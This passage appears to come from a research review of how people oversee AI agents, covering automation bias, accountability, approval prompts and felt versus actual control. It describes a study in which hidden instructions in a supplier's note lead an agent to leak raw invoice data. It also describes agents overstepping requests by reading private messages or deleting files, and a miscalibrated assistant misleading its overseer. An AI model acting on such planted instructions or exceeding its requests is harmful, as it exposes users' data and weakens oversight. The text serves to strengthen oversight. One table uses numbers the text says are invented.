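Confidence scores may still help overseers decide when to be sceptical. When people could see the scores, their agreement with the assistant's imposed choices on hard trials differed significantly between all three levels of reliability. Without the scores, it differed significantly only between the most and least reliable assistants. People could not reject those choices, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether the scores would have helped them stop more errors. The researchers also matched the scores to each assistant's accuracy, and an AI agent that reports high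 confidence in wrong choices could mislead its overseer.

### Making overseers answerable

Accountability is a different kind of remedy because it changes what people expect to happen after a mistake, rather than their sense of agency. Researchers have tested whether it reduces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it. In a commission error, the person follows the automation's incorrect advice without checking it, or despite evidence that it is wrong.

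In an experiment described in Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, eighty students monitored gauges and a map in a simulated flight, half of them with an automated aid. The aid failed to report 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid gave wrong advice on six other occasions, and students followed it on an average of 3.9 of them, although they knew that their other instruments were always accurate.

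The students thought the aid reported about 81% of events, when it actually reported 94%, so their reliance on it did not come simply from overestimating it. They responded correctly to more events overall than the students without the aid (89 against 84), but they relied on it even when a glance at a gauge would have revealed its mistake.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people were less prone to automation bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. What people are accountable for therefore matters, and a company that holds overseers accountable for clearing approvals quickly shouldn't expect the same benefit.

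The result only partly held for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who already *felt* accountable for how they worked with the automation did better. But the researchers made this comparison after the experiment, and careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

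A newer experiment with AI suggests that reminding people of their responsibility isn't enough to make them check more. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to select job applicants using an AI-based dashboard. Some people read that the system could make errors, some that they were responsible for the decision, and the rest only general information. Only the warning about errors increased checking. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants.

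Telling people "this is your decision" is different from making them justify it to someone or rewarding them for getting it right. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), better-aligned incentives reduced people's overreliance on AI advice and improved their joint performance with the AI. These results didn't require people to feel that they were causing the machine's actions. They support the idea that people's checking is linked to felt responsibility, or to the consequences of being wrong, and this link is separate from the one between the sense of agency and vigilance.

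### Choices, specific instructions and reflection

Leaving people a choice can increase their sense of agency and responsibility. Pagliari and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's sense of agency increased with the number of actions available. In the drone study by Faas and colleagues, people with two or more options felt more responsible than people with one, but did not make better decisions. The evidence that choice increases agency is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prevents errors.

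The evidence on asking for specific instructions is narrower. Didion and colleagues found that people judged themselves to have caused an outcome when they had specified it, but did not test whether these people would notice if the computer did something different. They plausibly would, because specific instructions give them a standard to check against. A developer who asks an agent to "delete the three tables on this list" can compare each command with the list, whereas one who asks it to "tidy up" has nothing to compare the commands with. This advantage would exist even if the developer felt no agency.

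Didion and colleagues also recommend designing systems that make people reflect on their actions and responsibility, but they did not test one. Work cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) provides some indirect support, showing that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide for themselves before seeing it. A coding agent could do this by asking the developer which tables they expect to lose before showing the command.

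Asking an extra question for every command would probably fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, because people who get used to prompts start approving actions without scrutiny. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing whether an action can be undone. Designers could use that information to reserve the extra question for permanent deletions, though this too is an untested recommendation.

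### Showing what an action will lead to

Many prompts don't give people enough information to reflect on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and identifies uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of them. These prompts showed commands but not their effects on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

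Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested better prompts with 80 volunteers. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report, and the agent then asks to send that report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

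Each volunteer judged six harmful requests and six legitimate ones using one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised to show the combined consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

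Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two prompts contained the same facts, and the difference in harmful approvals between them could be due to chance (95% credible interval from 20 points fewer to 4 points more). People found both prompts much more demanding than the short description.

Signal detection theory can show whether people had become better judges or just more reluctant to approve. Applying its formulas to the pooled approval rates gives a sensitivity of about 1.3 for the short description and 1.8 for the last prompt. The criterion fell from about 0.75 to 0.19. So people were both better at telling harmful requests from safe ones and more willing to block a request that looked suspicious.

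The experiment by Hossain and colleagues is much closer to a test of oversight than any of the binding experiments, because people had to find errors and could stop them. However, half of the requests were harmful, which is far more than most overseers will meet at work. The experiment also did not measure the sense of agency, which isn't needed to explain why people made better decisions when they could see what they were deciding.

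### Feeling in control without being protected

A remedy that increases felt control without helping people catch errors may do harm. Designers can increase the feeling very easily. For example, a flash made people feel slightly more control over a circle that stopped by itself. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had a control setting, whether or not the setting worked.

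Pagliari and colleagues suggest weighing the ethical questions raised by illusions of control against the possible benefit of keeping operators engaged. This is the best argument for making operators feel more in control without giving them more actual control. An operator who mistakenly thinks their input matters might keep watching and be ready when it does. But nobody seems to have shown that such an illusion helps people detect failures, and it could convince them that they have done enough.

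*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows that people's ratings of control can be a poor indicator of how well they are protected. In the study, 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised an AI agent through 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

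One group approved or denied every action. In another, an AI model allowed some actions automatically and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data.

Participants with their own rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that approved each action and 54% in the group with automated review. But people in all three groups reported high control, and their ratings did not differ reliably. A company that chose between these designs by asking users whether they felt in control could therefore have chosen the one that blocked the fewest unrequested actions.

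Most of the failures came from approvals at the prompt rather than careless rules. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, but then approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. They may have relaxed because they thought their rules were already protecting them, but Yan did not test this.

The comparison is limited because Yan recruited extra participants only for the group with their own rules, so random assignment did not fully determine who was in each group. Some participants may also have welcomed an unrequested action. All 31 participants in that group who were asked whether the agent could call the airport to confirm a flight said yes. Approving the permanent deletion of a file that nobody mentioned is harder to defend.

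People can also become more confident in their checking without good reason. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface for reviewing an agent's steps raised people's confidence, especially when they were wrong. Confidence in a judgement is different from the sense of agency, but too much of either could lead an overseer to stop checking too soon.

Feeling in control can also distort blame. Someone whose interface made them feel in charge may readily accept fault for an accident, and a record of their approvals will seem to confirm it. The organisation then has less reason to ask whether they could have known what they were approving. If a designer makes overseers feel more in control without giving them more power or information, they become easier to blame but no better able to prevent harm.

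### Checking that felt and actual control match

Designers should aim to match operators' sense of control to their actual control, which requires measuring both. For a developer who approves an AI agent's commands, actual control depends on whether the "reject" button stops a command before it does damage, and whether the developer rejects harmful commands and lets safe ones run.

Engineers can test the button without the developer by rejecting commands on a copy of the database and confirming that nothing changes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. Engineers could test the developer's judgement this way, for example by mixing 20 harmful commands with 380 safe ones and running them all on the copy.

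Afterwards, developers would rate how much control they felt and estimate what share of the harmful commands they had blocked. The estimate is useful because it is on the same scale as the true result, whereas nobody can say what share of harmful commands a control rating of 5 out of 7 should correspond to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company tries three prompts on large groups of developers:

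| Prompt | Rated control (1 to 7) | Harmful commands they think they blocked | Harmful commands they blocked | Safe commands they blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command only | 5.5 | 80% | 50% | 5% |
| Command only, with a button that lights up | 6.0 | 85% | 50% | 5% |
| Command, its effects and whether they can be undone | 5.0 | 80% | 80% | 5% |

The light makes developers feel more in control but widens the gap between how much they think they blocked and how much they actually blocked, from 30 to 35 percentage points. The prompt that shows a command's effects closes the gap and prevents more harm, although developers feel less in control, perhaps because it reminds them how much the agent could destroy. The company should choose that prompt, but would choose wrongly if it looked only at the ratings of control.

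The test works better for comparing prompts than for judging individuals. If one developer blocks 10 of the 20 harmful commands, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. But if a large group using the same prompt blocks only half, the company knows that typical developers using that prompt miss many harmful commands. It would then be unfair to blame one developer for the next missed command.

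Some developers may feel little control and still block nearly every harmful command. Making them feel more in charge would not solve any safety problem and could create one if they then checked commands less carefully.
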